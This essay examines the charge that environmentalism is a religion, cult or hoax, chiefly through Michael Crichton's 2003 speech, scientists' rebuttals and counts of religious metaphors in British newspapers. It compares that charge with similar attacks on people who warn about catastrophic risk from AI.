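# Environmentalism as a "Religion" and the "Climate Cult": A Precedent for AI Safety

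## What it means to call a warning a religion

Opponents of climate policy have long described environmentalism as a religion, and some later called climate advocates a cult. The best-known version of the religion comparison is the novelist Michael Crichton's *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club* (2003). People who warn about artificial intelligence now face similar language. In September 2026, President Donald Trump put fears of AI on the same list of "hoaxes" as climate change, as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). "Religion", "cult" and "hoax" are different accusations, and each requires different evidence.

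### Two warnings and the policies attached to them

The core claims of climate science are that the planet is warming, that greenhouse gases from human activity are the main cause, and that the warming does serious harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research, supports these claims in its assessment reports. *You are right. I am ALARMED* (2020) puts the scientific consensus on human-caused warming at more than 97 percent, a figure that comes from John Cook and colleagues' 2013 count of published papers.

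Climate policy aims to cut those emissions. The main attempts in the United States include a 2009 bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rules for power stations. Science alone cannot settle how much a country should spend now to spare people harm later, so a person can accept every finding and still oppose a particular bill. A climate contrarian goes further and publicly disputes that warming is real, mainly human-caused, or serious enough to justify cutting emissions. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) sorts contrarian claims into five families: warming is not happening, humans are not causing it, it is not bad, the solutions will not work, and climate science or scientists are unreliable. The claim that environmentalism is a religion belongs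 in the last family because it is about the people who give the warning.

AI risk advocates campaign publicly for regulation of AI developers, and some for slower development, because they think advanced systems might cause catastrophe, including human extinction. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes the central fear, which is that a superhuman AI may destroy humanity as a by-product of pursuing something else, much as humans wiped out the mammoths, unless its developers take extreme care over its values. The argument is that ordinary matter can produce minds, nothing caps intelligence at the human level, computers run far faster than brains, and a machine able to redesign itself could improve very quickly. Critics often call the advocates doomers, a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may well destroy humanity.

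Readers can accept part of this case and doubt the rest. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates. The reviewer agrees that a superintelligent machine could probably kill everyone, but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to defend their later assumptions, including that the danger requires immediate action.

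### Faith, manipulation and deceit

To call a movement's warning a religion is to claim that it rests on faith rather than evidence. To support that claim, a critic has to show how members treat evidence. For example, members might keep the belief whatever the measurements were, or respond to each failed prediction by moving the date. Talk of sin and salvation in a leaflet is weak evidence of either behavior.

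Calling a movement a cult is harsher than calling it a religion, because it adds accusations of manipulation, obedience to leaders and fanaticism. An outsider can look for signs of these, such as recruiters hiding what members will have to do, leaders punishing dissent, or members waiting for one person's answer when a new question comes up. Plenty of religious congregations would show none of these signs, so evidence of faith does not by itself show that a group is a cult.

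To call a warning a hoax is to claim that somebody knowingly invented the danger. The accuser has to show both that the warning is false and that the people who issued it knew it was false. Internal documents or private messages could show that they knew, but a failed prediction could not, since honest people often make predictions that fail.

Calling a warning a hoax conflicts with calling it a religion, because nobody can sincerely believe a warning while knowing it to be false. A critic can avoid the contradiction by claiming that cynical leaders deceive trusting followers, but then has to prove both the leaders' deceit and the followers' credulity. Speakers often make both charges without offering that proof. In his speech, for instance, Crichton accuses environmentalists both of unshakeable faith and of telling lies they know to be lies.

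Researchers who classify such speech have trouble separating the accusations. Coan and colleagues merged their categories for "movement is unreliable" and "climate is a conspiracy" after finding that the two overlapped. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026), which classifies videos, uses a single category for claims that climate science and the climate movement are "unreliable/fabricated". Readers can therefore use such counts to see how often contrarians attack scientists and activists, but not how often they call them liars rather than dupes.

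### Three readings of the religion charge

Someone who calls a warning a religion may mean that the belief is false, that the believers reason badly, or that the movement serves religious needs by giving its members purpose, fellowship, a moral code and a story of fall and rescue. Evidence about the atmosphere, or about AI systems, bears on whether the belief is false. To find out whether believers reason badly, a critic has to watch how they respond to contrary evidence. Whether a movement serves religious needs is a question for sociologists.

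A movement can serve religious needs and still be right. Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and an engineer publishes measurements showing that the wall shifts a little each month. Some residents form a group that meets every Sunday to sing, confess to having ignored the cracks for years, and tell newcomers that the work has given their lives a purpose. A sociologist could fairly say that the group does for its members what a church does, but the wall would still be moving. A member who joined because his sister did and has never looked at the figures reasons badly, but he is still right about the dam.

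The web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared AI risk advocacy to a religion in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), under the heading "Religion 2.0". He says believers imagine building a being with the powers of God, hope it will make them immortal, feel that they must act at once, and ask for money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk. Nearly everything on Cegłowski's list concerns the needs that the belief serves. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. Cegłowski also argues separately that the danger is unreal, and those arguments need an answer whether or not the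 religious comparison is fair.

### The genetic fallacy

People who call a warning a religion often argue that its believers hold it because it gives them meaning, and that it is therefore false. This is the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from or who holds it, without examining the evidence for it. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a listener dismisses a senator's reasons because her idea came from a dream. C. S. Lewis thought the habit so common that he gave it a mocking name, "Bulverism". In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he insists that a critic show a belief is wrong on logical grounds before looking for its psychological causes.

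In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a historical example. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer. When other countries considered bans much later, tobacco companies brought up the Nazi precedent. The precedent was irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence showed that smoking does harm.

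*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) explains most clearly why a belief's unreliable source is not enough to show that the belief is false. Suppose a man forms a belief by wishful thinking, or by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Once a listener learns this, the man's word is no longer a reason to agree with him. The belief may still be true, since the toy gives the right answer half the time. A critic who concludes that the belief is probably false would have to show that the man used an "anti-reliable" method, one that yields false beliefs far more often than true ones. Klement thinks such methods are rare.

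Critics of doomsday movements can try to meet that standard by pointing to the many failed predictions of the end of the world. MIRI concedes that most believers in an imminent transformation of the world have been wrong. This is a better argument than name-calling because it rests on how often such predictions have failed, but its force depends on which warnings are compared. Climate scientists' warnings seem doubtful when grouped with those of end-times preachers and much more credible when grouped with early warnings about tobacco. MIRI adds that arguments of this type count equally against unusual claims that are correct. Someone relying on them would have bet that the Wright brothers could not fly. A bad record for similar warnings justifies initial doubt but is a poor reason to ignore specific evidence.

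### When an outsider has to trust the believers

Most people cannot check a climate model or assess a technical argument about machine goals, so they rely on people who can, and how those people form their beliefs becomes part of the evidence. This is the legitimate exception to the genetic fallacy. Boudry argues that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only for someone who has solid independent grounds for it. His example is the Ouija board, on which a cup seems to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists found that the participants push the cup themselves with tiny, unconscious muscle movements. The moving cup is therefore no longer a reason to believe in ghosts, although the finding does not prove that there are none.

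Boudry and Klement differ more in tone than in substance. A listener who learns that a source is unreliable goes back to what he or she would have thought without it. For ghosts, that is almost complete disbelief, while for warming it is a view based on the physics and the temperature record.

Cegłowski builds his case on this exception. He imagines visitors in robes who argue for an hour that a UFO will arrive in two years. You cannot fault their reasoning, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Taking the "inside view" means judging their arguments, while taking the "outside view" means judging everything else about them. Cegłowski would trust the outside view here. MIRI accepts that appearances matter at first, but holds that they matter much less once a listener has heard good arguments. The dispute depends on whether the listener can tell good arguments from merely clever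 ones. An expert often can, but a layperson who has lost debates to cranks before has some reason to be cautious.

Laypeople do have other things to go on. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments that each side gives, and whether the other side can answer them
- how many other experts agree
- credentials and the judgment of people who assess experts
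- interests and biases
- past track records

Interests can matter a good deal. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Contrarians and advocates can both use this check, since a research community may also exaggerate its findings to win funding. Track records may be the best guide, because a question that only specialists can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell.

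Counting experts has a weakness, and it explains why a true cult label would do real damage. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let H be the claim that the danger is real, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. X's belief should multiply a listener's odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false).

Y's agreement multiplies the odds again by

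P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

If Y copies X regardless of the facts, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert is four times as likely to endorse a real danger as an unreal one. Two such experts who judge independently raise the odds that the danger is real sixteenfold, while one expert with a thousand followers who always copy the expert raises them only fourfold. A follower who copies X only 40 percent of the time also adds no evidence, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

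For climate change this worry has limited force. Goldman thinks a novice may presume some independence among scientists who can be expected to criticize one another. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge whom to trust on human-caused warming. Forecasts of AI catastrophe leave more room for the worry. MIRI itself wrote that people who study threats to human survival have to rely heavily on abstract argument, because a full test could be fatal. Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". When Boing Boing quoted the line in 2026, it left out "given our current technology", which limits the claim to the technology of 2016.

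### What to ask of each case

To judge a particular use of the religion charge, we need to know what the speaker said, what policy was at stake, how scientists or activists replied, and what evidence exists that the words had any effect. A wish to block the policy also has to be shown from the record, and advocates who assume it was the speaker's only motive commit the genetic fallacy themselves. A person who opposes a carbon tax may sincerely think that climate activists reason badly, and may be right about some of them.

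Coan and colleagues collected 255,449 documents from 1998 to 2020, published by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs. The think tanks talked more about the harms of climate policy when a bill appeared and again before a vote. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives took up the bill to cap emissions, this theme made up over 40 percent of their contrarian claims. Speeches in Congress follow a similar pattern. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, found that around the time of that bill, roughly 15 percent of speeches that mentioned climate change contained contrarian claims.

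Attacks on the climate movement, the category that includes the religion charge, followed a somewhat different timeline. In the think-tank documents, they rose from 2005 and first peaked in 2006 and 2007, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award and Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. Publicity for the movement explains this peak at least as well as any bill does. The attacks peaked again in late 2009 with "Climategate", the controversy over emails taken from climate scientists. The controversy broke shortly before a United Nations climate summit, and Coan and colleagues presume, but do not demonstrate, that somebody timed it to undermine the talks.

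Among 14 think tanks with usable funding data, those that got a larger share of their income from ten central conservative donors also devoted more of their claims to attacking climate science and the movement. The sample is small, and the donors may have chosen organizations that already held these views. To show what one speaker wanted, a critic needs evidence about that speaker, such as a speech that goes directly from the word "religion" to a call to vote against a bill.

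## Michael Crichton's 2003 speech and the scientists' replies

Michael Crichton made the religion charge famous in a speech on September 15, 2003, at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco. Crichton had a medical degree from Harvard and was best known for *Jurassic Park*. He told his audience that people have a duty to consider the environment and that "we need an environmental movement", but complained that people were running the existing one as a religion. He asked for stricter standards of evidence and a new federal agency to apply them. He did not ask anyone to vote against a bill.

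### The argument of the speech

Crichton had made part of the argument eight months earlier in *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (Crichton, 2003), a lecture at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He called the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) a religion, defining faith as firm belief in something for which there is no proof. SETI researchers, he said, relied on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying factors whose values nobody knows. He argued that scientists' tolerance of SETI had lowered their standards and opened the way for weak claims about nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet after a nuclear war), second-hand smoke and finally global warming. He did not call climate science a religion, but he said that scientists had treated Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician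 who criticized environmentalists' claims, as a heretic, and he cast the magazine *Scientific American* as "Mother Church".

In September he turned from scientists to environmentalists. He began with anthropology, which he had studied in college, and said that certain social structures, including religion, appear in every society. People who give up God still need something that gives their lives meaning and shapes their sense of the world, he argued, so a religion suppressed in one form comes back in another. He said that among "urban atheists" it had come back as environmentalism.

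Crichton supported this by matching environmental beliefs to Jewish and Christian ones. In his comparison, unspoiled nature is Eden, pollution is the fall, organic food is the communion wafer, and a judgment day awaits all "energy sinners" unless they find salvation in sustainability. He said he couldn't talk people out of these beliefs, just as he couldn't talk a Christian out of believing in the resurrection, because they are matters of faith.

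He then attacked some of the beliefs directly. He said there had never been an Eden, since most children once died young, early peoples fought constant wars, and the first Americans wiped out hundreds of species of large animals. He also said that environmentalists' doomsday predictions had failed, including runaway population growth, the exhaustion of oil, mass starvation in the United States and the loss of half of all species by 2000. He argued that a scientific movement would have grown more cautious after so many failures, but that environmentalists behaved like the man on the sidewalk whose placard announces the end of the world, and who paints a new date on it when the day passes.

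Crichton wanted a higher standard for what counts as knowledge. He argued that natural systems are complex, so people who manage them should try different methods and accept the results. He thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was so politicized that it was "probably better to shut it down and start over", with a body closer to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The new body would pay more than one group to do the same research. Someone who thinks environmentalism is nothing like a religion could still support that proposal.

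### From the shape of a myth to indifference to facts

Crichton changed his definition of religion partway through the speech. He began by counting as religious any belief that gives life meaning and shapes a person's view of the world. Later he said a defining feature of religion is that facts do not trouble believers. But people hold many beliefs that give their lives meaning and that they would still revise in light of evidence. In the Caltech lecture, Crichton recalled thinking as a child that science was "the best and greatest hope for mankind". That belief clearly shaped his view of the world, but he would hardly have agreed that it made him indifferent to facts.

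The comparison with Eden does not help determine whether an account of environmental damage is true, because a true account can have the same shape. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, gave such an account in 2005 on the same Senate panel as Crichton (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *The Role of Science in Environmental Policy Making*, 2007). The ozone layer had always shielded life from harmful sunlight. People then invented chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal and went into thousands of products but turned out to threaten the shield. Governments agreed to restrict them before it was too late. The story has an original harmony, a fall, a coming judgment and salvation through abstinence. When diplomats signed the treaty, the danger was still an unproved theory. Six months later, measurements from an Antarctic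 expedition confirmed that the chemicals were destroying ozone.

The comparison to the man with the placard is a better argument, because it concerns how believers respond when they are wrong. To apply it, Crichton needed examples of people who had made a prediction, watched it fail and carried on as before. But most of the predictions he listed in the speech were separate ones by people he did not name. His best example, from the Caltech lecture, is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later that four billion would die in the 1980s. (Crichton dated the earlier prediction to 1960, but it comes from Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*.) Ehrlich was badly wrong, and his readers had good reason to discount his later warnings. His record is much weaker evidence about climate scientists, who were studying a different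 question with different methods.

Population forecasts fit Crichton's charge poorly, because forecasters revised them as new data arrived. By his own account, serious forecasts of the eventual world population fell from 20 billion to 9 billion over his lifetime as birth rates declined. His real target was activists who had switched from fearing overpopulation to fearing a shrinking population without admitting their mistake, but he did not name any.

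He also said that he could cite leading journals for his facts, but that the references would affect only "a handful" of his listeners, because religious beliefs do not depend on facts. This made his charge hard to test, because anyone who asked for the evidence and remained unconvinced would look like another believer.

### Five factual claims

Crichton spoke longest about DDT, an insecticide the EPA banned in 1972. He said that it did not cause cancer or kill birds, that the officials who banned it knew it did not cause cancer, and that the ban had killed tens of millions of people, mostly children, by weakening the fight against malaria. The claim about officials had some basis. In a forum thread about the speech, *Are these enivronmental myths?*, a reader quoted an EPA judge who had concluded after seven months of testimony that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and did not harm wild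 birds. The agency banned it anyway. But *Michael Crichton, a Second-Rate Michael Moore?* (History News Network, 2003) pointed out that the studies of harm to animals had found that DDT impaired reproduction, so evidence about cancer could not refute them. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans.

The death toll has even less support. According to Environmental History's *This Day in History*, the dispute was about unrestrained spraying on farms, and no ban covered uses that protect human health, such as treating mosquito nets. *Michael Crichton hysterical for DDT* (2007) adds that the campaign to eradicate malaria faltered partly because the parasites became resistant to antimalarial drugs, which DDT could not solve. A more careful version of Crichton's complaint is that rich countries' trade rules discourage poor countries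 from spraying. Senator James Inhofe told the 2005 hearing that the European Union had warned Uganda that using DDT would endanger its exports. Such pressure may have caused deaths, but it does not establish that there were tens of millions.

**Second-hand smoke.** Crichton told the club that it was "not a health hazard to anyone and never was". He had given his reasons at Caltech. In 1993 the EPA attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year to second-hand smoke, using eleven studies that together gave a relative risk of 1.19, meaning exposed nonsmokers got the disease 19 percent more often. The result missed the usual 95 percent confidence level, so the agency used 90 percent. In 1998 a federal judge ruled that the agency had settled on its conclusion in advance, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in December 2002, holding that the courts could not review the report. These serious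 criticisms of one report could justify calling the evidence uncertain, but not calling smoke harmless, because a result that misses a statistical threshold does not prove there is no effect. In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease in nonsmoking adults.

Crichton's claims about population were better supported. Birth rates were falling almost everywhere, and the famines Ehrlich predicted had not come. But the forecasts Crichton quoted now look too low. At Caltech he mentioned an estimate of 7 billion "and falling" for 2100. The world passed 8 billion in 2022, and in 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

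Crichton called the evidence for warming "far weaker than its proponents would ever admit", but they had already admitted its limits in print. *Michael Crichton and Global Warming* (Sandalow 2005) quotes a 2001 report that the National Academy of Sciences wrote for the Bush White House. The Academy stated that temperatures were rising, probably mostly because of human activity, but that it could not rule out a significant natural contribution.

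Crichton (2005) set out his fuller case in *The Case for Skepticism on Global Warming*, delivered at the National Press Club in Washington in January 2005. He put the warming of the twentieth century at 0.6°C and suggested that cities and changes in land use might account for 0.35°C of this and the sun for 0.25°C. That would leave nothing for carbon dioxide, although Crichton concluded only that nobody knew its share. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, had put the effect of cities at no more than 0.05°C. Sandalow noted that the oceans had warmed and that glaciers were melting far from any city. Crichton himself reported that Sami Solanki, the solar researcher he relied on, did not think the sun could explain recent temperatures.

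Crichton said that a "blue-ribbon panel" in *Science* had found no known technology able to halt the rise of carbon dioxide, so without something like nuclear fusion "all efforts would be a waste of time". The physicist Martin Hoffert led the November 2002 paper's 18 authors, who included Exxon Mobil staff, as Willett noted in *Future energy sources*. According to the University of North Texas' *Scientists Tackle the Question* (2002), they found that no existing alternative source or combination of sources could adequately replace fossil fuels, and they called for massive research.

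Crichton reported that much fairly, and he was right that the team disagreed with the IPCC. But the team did not regard efforts in the meantime as wasted. In NASA Goddard's summary of the work, *Energy for a Greenhouse Planet*, Hoffert called for lower energy demand as well as new sources. MIT News quoted the view that carbon capture technology already existed and lacked only economic incentives. In 2004, Pacala and Socolow's *Stabilization Wedges*, published in the same journal, argued that existing technologies could deal with the problem for the next fifty years. The disagreement mattered for policy because the Bush administration was stressing the need for "revolutionary technologies", as Grist reported in *Climate Stability Possible with Current Technology, Researchers Say*.

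### From the Commonwealth Club to the Senate

On December 15, 2003, three months after the speech, the economist Brian Mannix emailed its full text to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), calling it "so striking, and so relevant" that he wanted it on the record. OMB, which oversees federal regulation, was asking for comments on a plan to make agencies put scientific information through peer review. The plan resembled what Crichton had asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* explains that it covered virtually all agencies and any study that regulators might use, if the study could have a "clear and substantial impact" on important decisions.

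OMB published the plan on September 15, 2003, the day Crichton spoke, so the speech cannot have inspired it. OMB (2005) counted 187 public comments before issuing the final version, and Mannix's email does not show that the speech changed anything in it. Mannix was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to the Reason Foundation's *Brian Mannix*, and had worked in the 1980s for the OMB office that reviews regulations. According to the Federalist Society's *Brian Mannix*, he was the EPA's associate administrator for policy, economics and innovation from 2005 to 2009. An admirer of the speech therefore held a senior post in the agency that Crichton had wanted to shut down. The email is not evidence that he got the post because of the speech or that he shared Crichton's view of the agency.

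Crichton put his doubts about warming into a thriller, *State of Fear* (2004), in which an undercover professor fights environmental terrorists who stage "natural" disasters. The book has graphs and footnotes, and ends with a message from the author. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it in *Science Fiction*, calling it "half didactic tract" and half roller-coaster ride, and recommended it for Christmas.

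The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh read long passages from the 2003 speech on September 22, 2005 (The Rush Limbaugh Show, *Crichton*, 2005). He introduced it as a week old, though it was two years old. Hurricane Katrina had just devastated the Gulf Coast, and another storm was approaching. Limbaugh used the speech against people who blamed the hurricanes on warming, and on President George W. Bush for not backing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit emissions. He stopped reading at the passage about early American hunters, so his listeners did not hear Crichton say that an environmental movement was needed. Limbaugh also said that he had called environmentalism a religion himself. The show's transcript lists two earlier items on this theme, but both are from 2004, after Crichton's speech, so they do not show whether he got the idea from Crichton.

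Six days after that broadcast, Crichton testified before the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. Its chairman, Inhofe, had suggested in a 2003 speech that global warming was a hoax. He said he had tried to make *State of Fear* required reading for the committee and called its footnotes "incontrovertibly scientific". Senator James Jeffords, speaking for the minority, asked why a novelist was the key witness a month after Katrina. The crowd spilled into the hallway, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Senate Hearing Demonstrates Wide Disagreement About Climate Change* (2005).

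Crichton left the religion charge out of his oral testimony. In 2003 he had accused environmental groups of telling deliberate lies, but he now said he was not questioning the motives of climate scientists. He compared their work unfavorably with drug trials, in which separate teams plan a study, give the drug, assess the patients and analyze the results. He criticized the "hockey stick", a graph by the climate scientist Michael Mann that shows a sharp recent rise in temperature after centuries of little change. He said two outsiders had found grave errors in it that climate scientists had missed. He called for independent checks, much as he had in 2003, and asked the government to fund three independent teams on important questions. He also said that officials should take climate change seriously but should not rely on predictions that nobody can verify.

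Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'* notes that a House subcommittee posted Crichton's Caltech lecture on its website and that the *Wall Street Journal* printed an excerpt after his death in 2008. Spread Great Ideas' *Michael Crichton* reprints the 2003 speech and advises readers to substitute "climate change" for "environmentalism". Crichton plausibly gave people who already agreed with him a famous name and a quotable text, but this republication is not evidence that he changed a law, a vote or public opinion. Inhofe had made his own speech before Crichton gave his.

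### How scientists and critics replied

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, reviewed *State of Fear* claim by claim in December 2004 on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. One character asks how carbon dioxide can explain recent warming if temperatures fell from 1940 to 1970 while carbon dioxide rose. Schmidt answered that other influences, such as volcanic eruptions and sulfate particles, can temporarily cool the planet. Models that included all the known influences roughly reproduced the global record, and nobody had reproduced the recent warming without greenhouse gases.

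The novel's heroes also blame the warming on growing cities. Schmidt cited a 2004 test of that idea. Wind disperses a city's heat, so if cities were distorting the record, still days should show more warming than windy ones. The two warming trends were almost identical.

In his closing message, Crichton guessed that the world would warm by about 0.8°C over the next century and said his guess was as good as the models' projections, which differed by 400 percent. Schmidt replied that the spread came mainly from different assumptions about future emissions. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the models projected warming of between 2.5°C and 4°C. Later measurements fit the models better than Crichton's guess. According to figures in Notes from the Road's *Science versus Pseudoscience*, the world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade from 1984 to 2017, and at that rate it would warm by 0.8°C in forty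 years.

The sharpest dispute concerned James Hansen, the director of Schmidt's institute, who had warned Congress about warming in 1988. A character in the novel says that Hansen overestimated it by 300 percent. In his 2005 reply, Hansen, in *Michael Crichton's "Scientific Method"*, explained that he and his colleagues had modeled three possible futures:

- Scenario A assumed rapid exponential growth in greenhouse gases and no large volcanic eruptions. Hansen had described it as "on the high side of reality".
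- Scenario B assumed moderate growth and three large eruptions in fifty years. He had called it "the most plausible".
- Scenario C assumed that greenhouse gases would stop increasing after 2000.

The 300 percent figure came from Pat Michaels, a climate contrarian. In a passage that Skeptical Science quotes, Michaels said that Hansen had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997, while the measured warming was 0.11°C. The difference is about 300 percent of the measured warming ((0.45 − 0.11) ÷ 0.11 ≈ 3.1), but Michaels had used Scenario A and erased the curves for B and C from Hansen's graph. The actual growth in greenhouse gases was closest to Scenario B, and Schmidt found that the warming projected under B for the decade was very close to the measurements. Hansen accused Crichton of accepting Michaels's version uncritically.

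Schmidt got one detail wrong when he wrote that Hansen had shown Congress only Scenario B. Hansen recalled showing a graph of all three scenarios and maps of B alone. Hansen called the close match between his forecast and the measured warming "fortuitous", because his 1988 model warmed by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, and scientists' best estimate had since fallen to about 3°C. By 2017 the measured warming lay between Scenarios B and C, largely because, as Notes from the Road explains, the Montreal Protocol had cut chlorofluorocarbons, which also trap heat. Adjusted for actual emissions, Scenario B matches the measured rate of warming. Unlike the man with the placard, Hansen published his assumptions, compared the forecast with later data and pointed out where the model was off.

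Mann answered the Caltech lecture on the same blog in *Michael Crichton's State of Confusion II* (2004), a post signed "mike". Crichton had complained that scientists no longer judged models by how well they matched real data. Mann pointed to a 54-page chapter on that subject in the IPCC report that Crichton listed in his own bibliography. Crichton had also asked why anyone should believe a forecast for the next century when nobody believes one for the next twelve hours. Mann replied that Crichton was confusing weather with climate. Forecasters can predict that July will be warmer than January in New York without knowing whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

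After the Senate hearing, Schmidt and Mann (2005), in *Inhofe and Crichton*, agreed with Crichton that a prediction is not a fact, but argued that predictions are still useful because scientists can test models against past changes in climate. They also pointed to another witness, the hurricane forecaster William Gray, who had predicted that the globe would begin to cool within five to eight years, though it continued to warm.

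None of these scientists discussed whether environmentalism is a religion. They were replying to Crichton's novel, Caltech lecture and testimony, where he based his case against climate science on claims about temperatures and models, so it made sense to answer those claims.

In December 2003, the critic at History News Network disputed both Crichton's claims about DDT and his charge that environmentalism is a religion. On the second point, the critic objected that Crichton had picked environmentalists with an Eden-like view of nature, caricatured them, and then implied that everyone else who cared about the environment was the same. This is a good objection, since Crichton offered no evidence of how many environmentalists think that way.

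Farrell (2004), in *Science and pseudoscience*, attacked the reasoning of the Caltech lecture. He summed it up as an argument that SETI is a religion, that scientists were wrong about nuclear winter, that they now agree about warming, and that warming is therefore a "pseudo-scientific religion". That conclusion does not follow, but Farrell stated it more bluntly than Crichton had. Farrell granted that scientists may treat dissenters as outcasts and that the desire for grants and publicity may corrupt research. He added that Lomborg, Crichton's example of a persecuted heretic, was convinced that global warming was real.

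In *State of Fear*, Crichton makes the related accusation that concern about global warming is a fad among people who follow the herd. Sandalow, an environmental policy expert at the Brookings Institution, conceded that most people with opinions about warming had not studied the science, but denied that this counted against the warnings about it. He argued that most people have not studied Social Security or the military budget either, and rely on those whose judgment they trust. The same is true of people who believe that cutting emissions would be ruinously expensive, and Crichton had expressed no outrage about them.

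Hardly anyone challenged Crichton's assumptions about religion. After his death, GetReligion's *Crichton* (2008), a commentary on press coverage of religion, remarked that his criticisms of global warming had attracted more hostility than his attacks on religion as the enemy of science. Yet his argument depends on that view. If religious people can change their minds when the evidence changes, calling environmentalism a religion would not show that environmentalists cannot change theirs.

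## Religious language in newspaper coverage of climate change

Researchers have counted religious words in newspapers and blogs to find out how common language like Crichton's became and who used it. Linguists use the term "religion metaphor" for any description of a secular subject in religious words such as sin, heretic or priest. People can use a religion metaphor without making the religion charge. A columnist who calls climate scientists "high priests" implies that their views rest on faith, but an activist who calls flying a "sin" is only saying that it is wrong.

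### A count of British newspapers

Woods, Fernández and Coen (2012), in *The use of religious metaphors by UK newspapers*, searched 14 national newspapers from July 8, 2003 to July 7, 2008. They looked for articles that a news database had indexed under climate change or global warming and that contained a word beginning with "religio", such as "religion" or "religiously". They read the roughly 850 results and kept the 122 that described climate change in religious terms, including readers' letters and articles that only reported someone else's metaphor. They left out articles in which religious leaders simply discussed the climate, and articles that applied religious words to something like recycling but not to climate change.

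The coders then split each metaphor into a target, the thing described, and a source, the religious idea used to describe it. One article contained the sentence "Global warming involves countless acts of sacrifice and abstention and propitiation." The sources are sacrifice, abstention and propitiation (appeasing a god). The target is unstated, but the writer clearly means behavior that cuts emissions. Pairing each source with that target gives three pairs. The coders counted each pair once per article, even if the writer repeated it. The 122 articles contained 453 pairs.

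To check that different coders made the same decisions, Woods and colleagues used the kappa statistic, which allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means coders agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.906 for deciding whether an article belonged in the sample and 0.747 for identifying the pairs. It was only 0.485 for judging an article's overall attitude, and that check covered 22 articles, so the attitude figures are the least reliable in the study.

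Coders marked an article as critical if it doubted that the climate was changing, that humans were the cause, or that emissions needed to fall. This rule puts a writer who accepted the science but opposed the policy in the same group as one who rejected both. By this measure, 70 of the 122 articles (57 percent) were critical and 22 (18 percent) were sympathetic. The rest were neutral, mixed or unclear. Five newspapers published 100 of the articles:

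| Newspaper | Articles with a religion metaphor | Share critical |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | 25 | 84% |
| The Daily Telegraph | 22 | 68% |
| The Times | 21 | 62% |
| The Guardian | 19 | 21% |
| The Independent | 13 | 31% |

The Mail, Telegraph and Times are conservative, and the Guardian and Independent are more liberal. The Guardian published almost as many of these articles as the Times, but far fewer of the Guardian's were critical.

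The yearly total rose from 5 articles in the first year to 52 in the year to July 2007, then fell to 36. The peak coincided with publicity for Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which prompted similar language in American newspapers. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Skeptical uses of religion in debate on climate change* (2012), conservatives wrote more than 150 opinion pieces about the film, its Academy Award or Gore's Nobel Peace Prize, and roughly 40 percent of them used words such as "prophet", "dogma" or "heresy". In the year before that survey appeared, ten of about 100 conservative opinion pieces that mentioned warming equated accepting the science with religious belief. The two figures do not establish a decline, because the earlier one covers only reactions to Gore and counts a much wider range of language.

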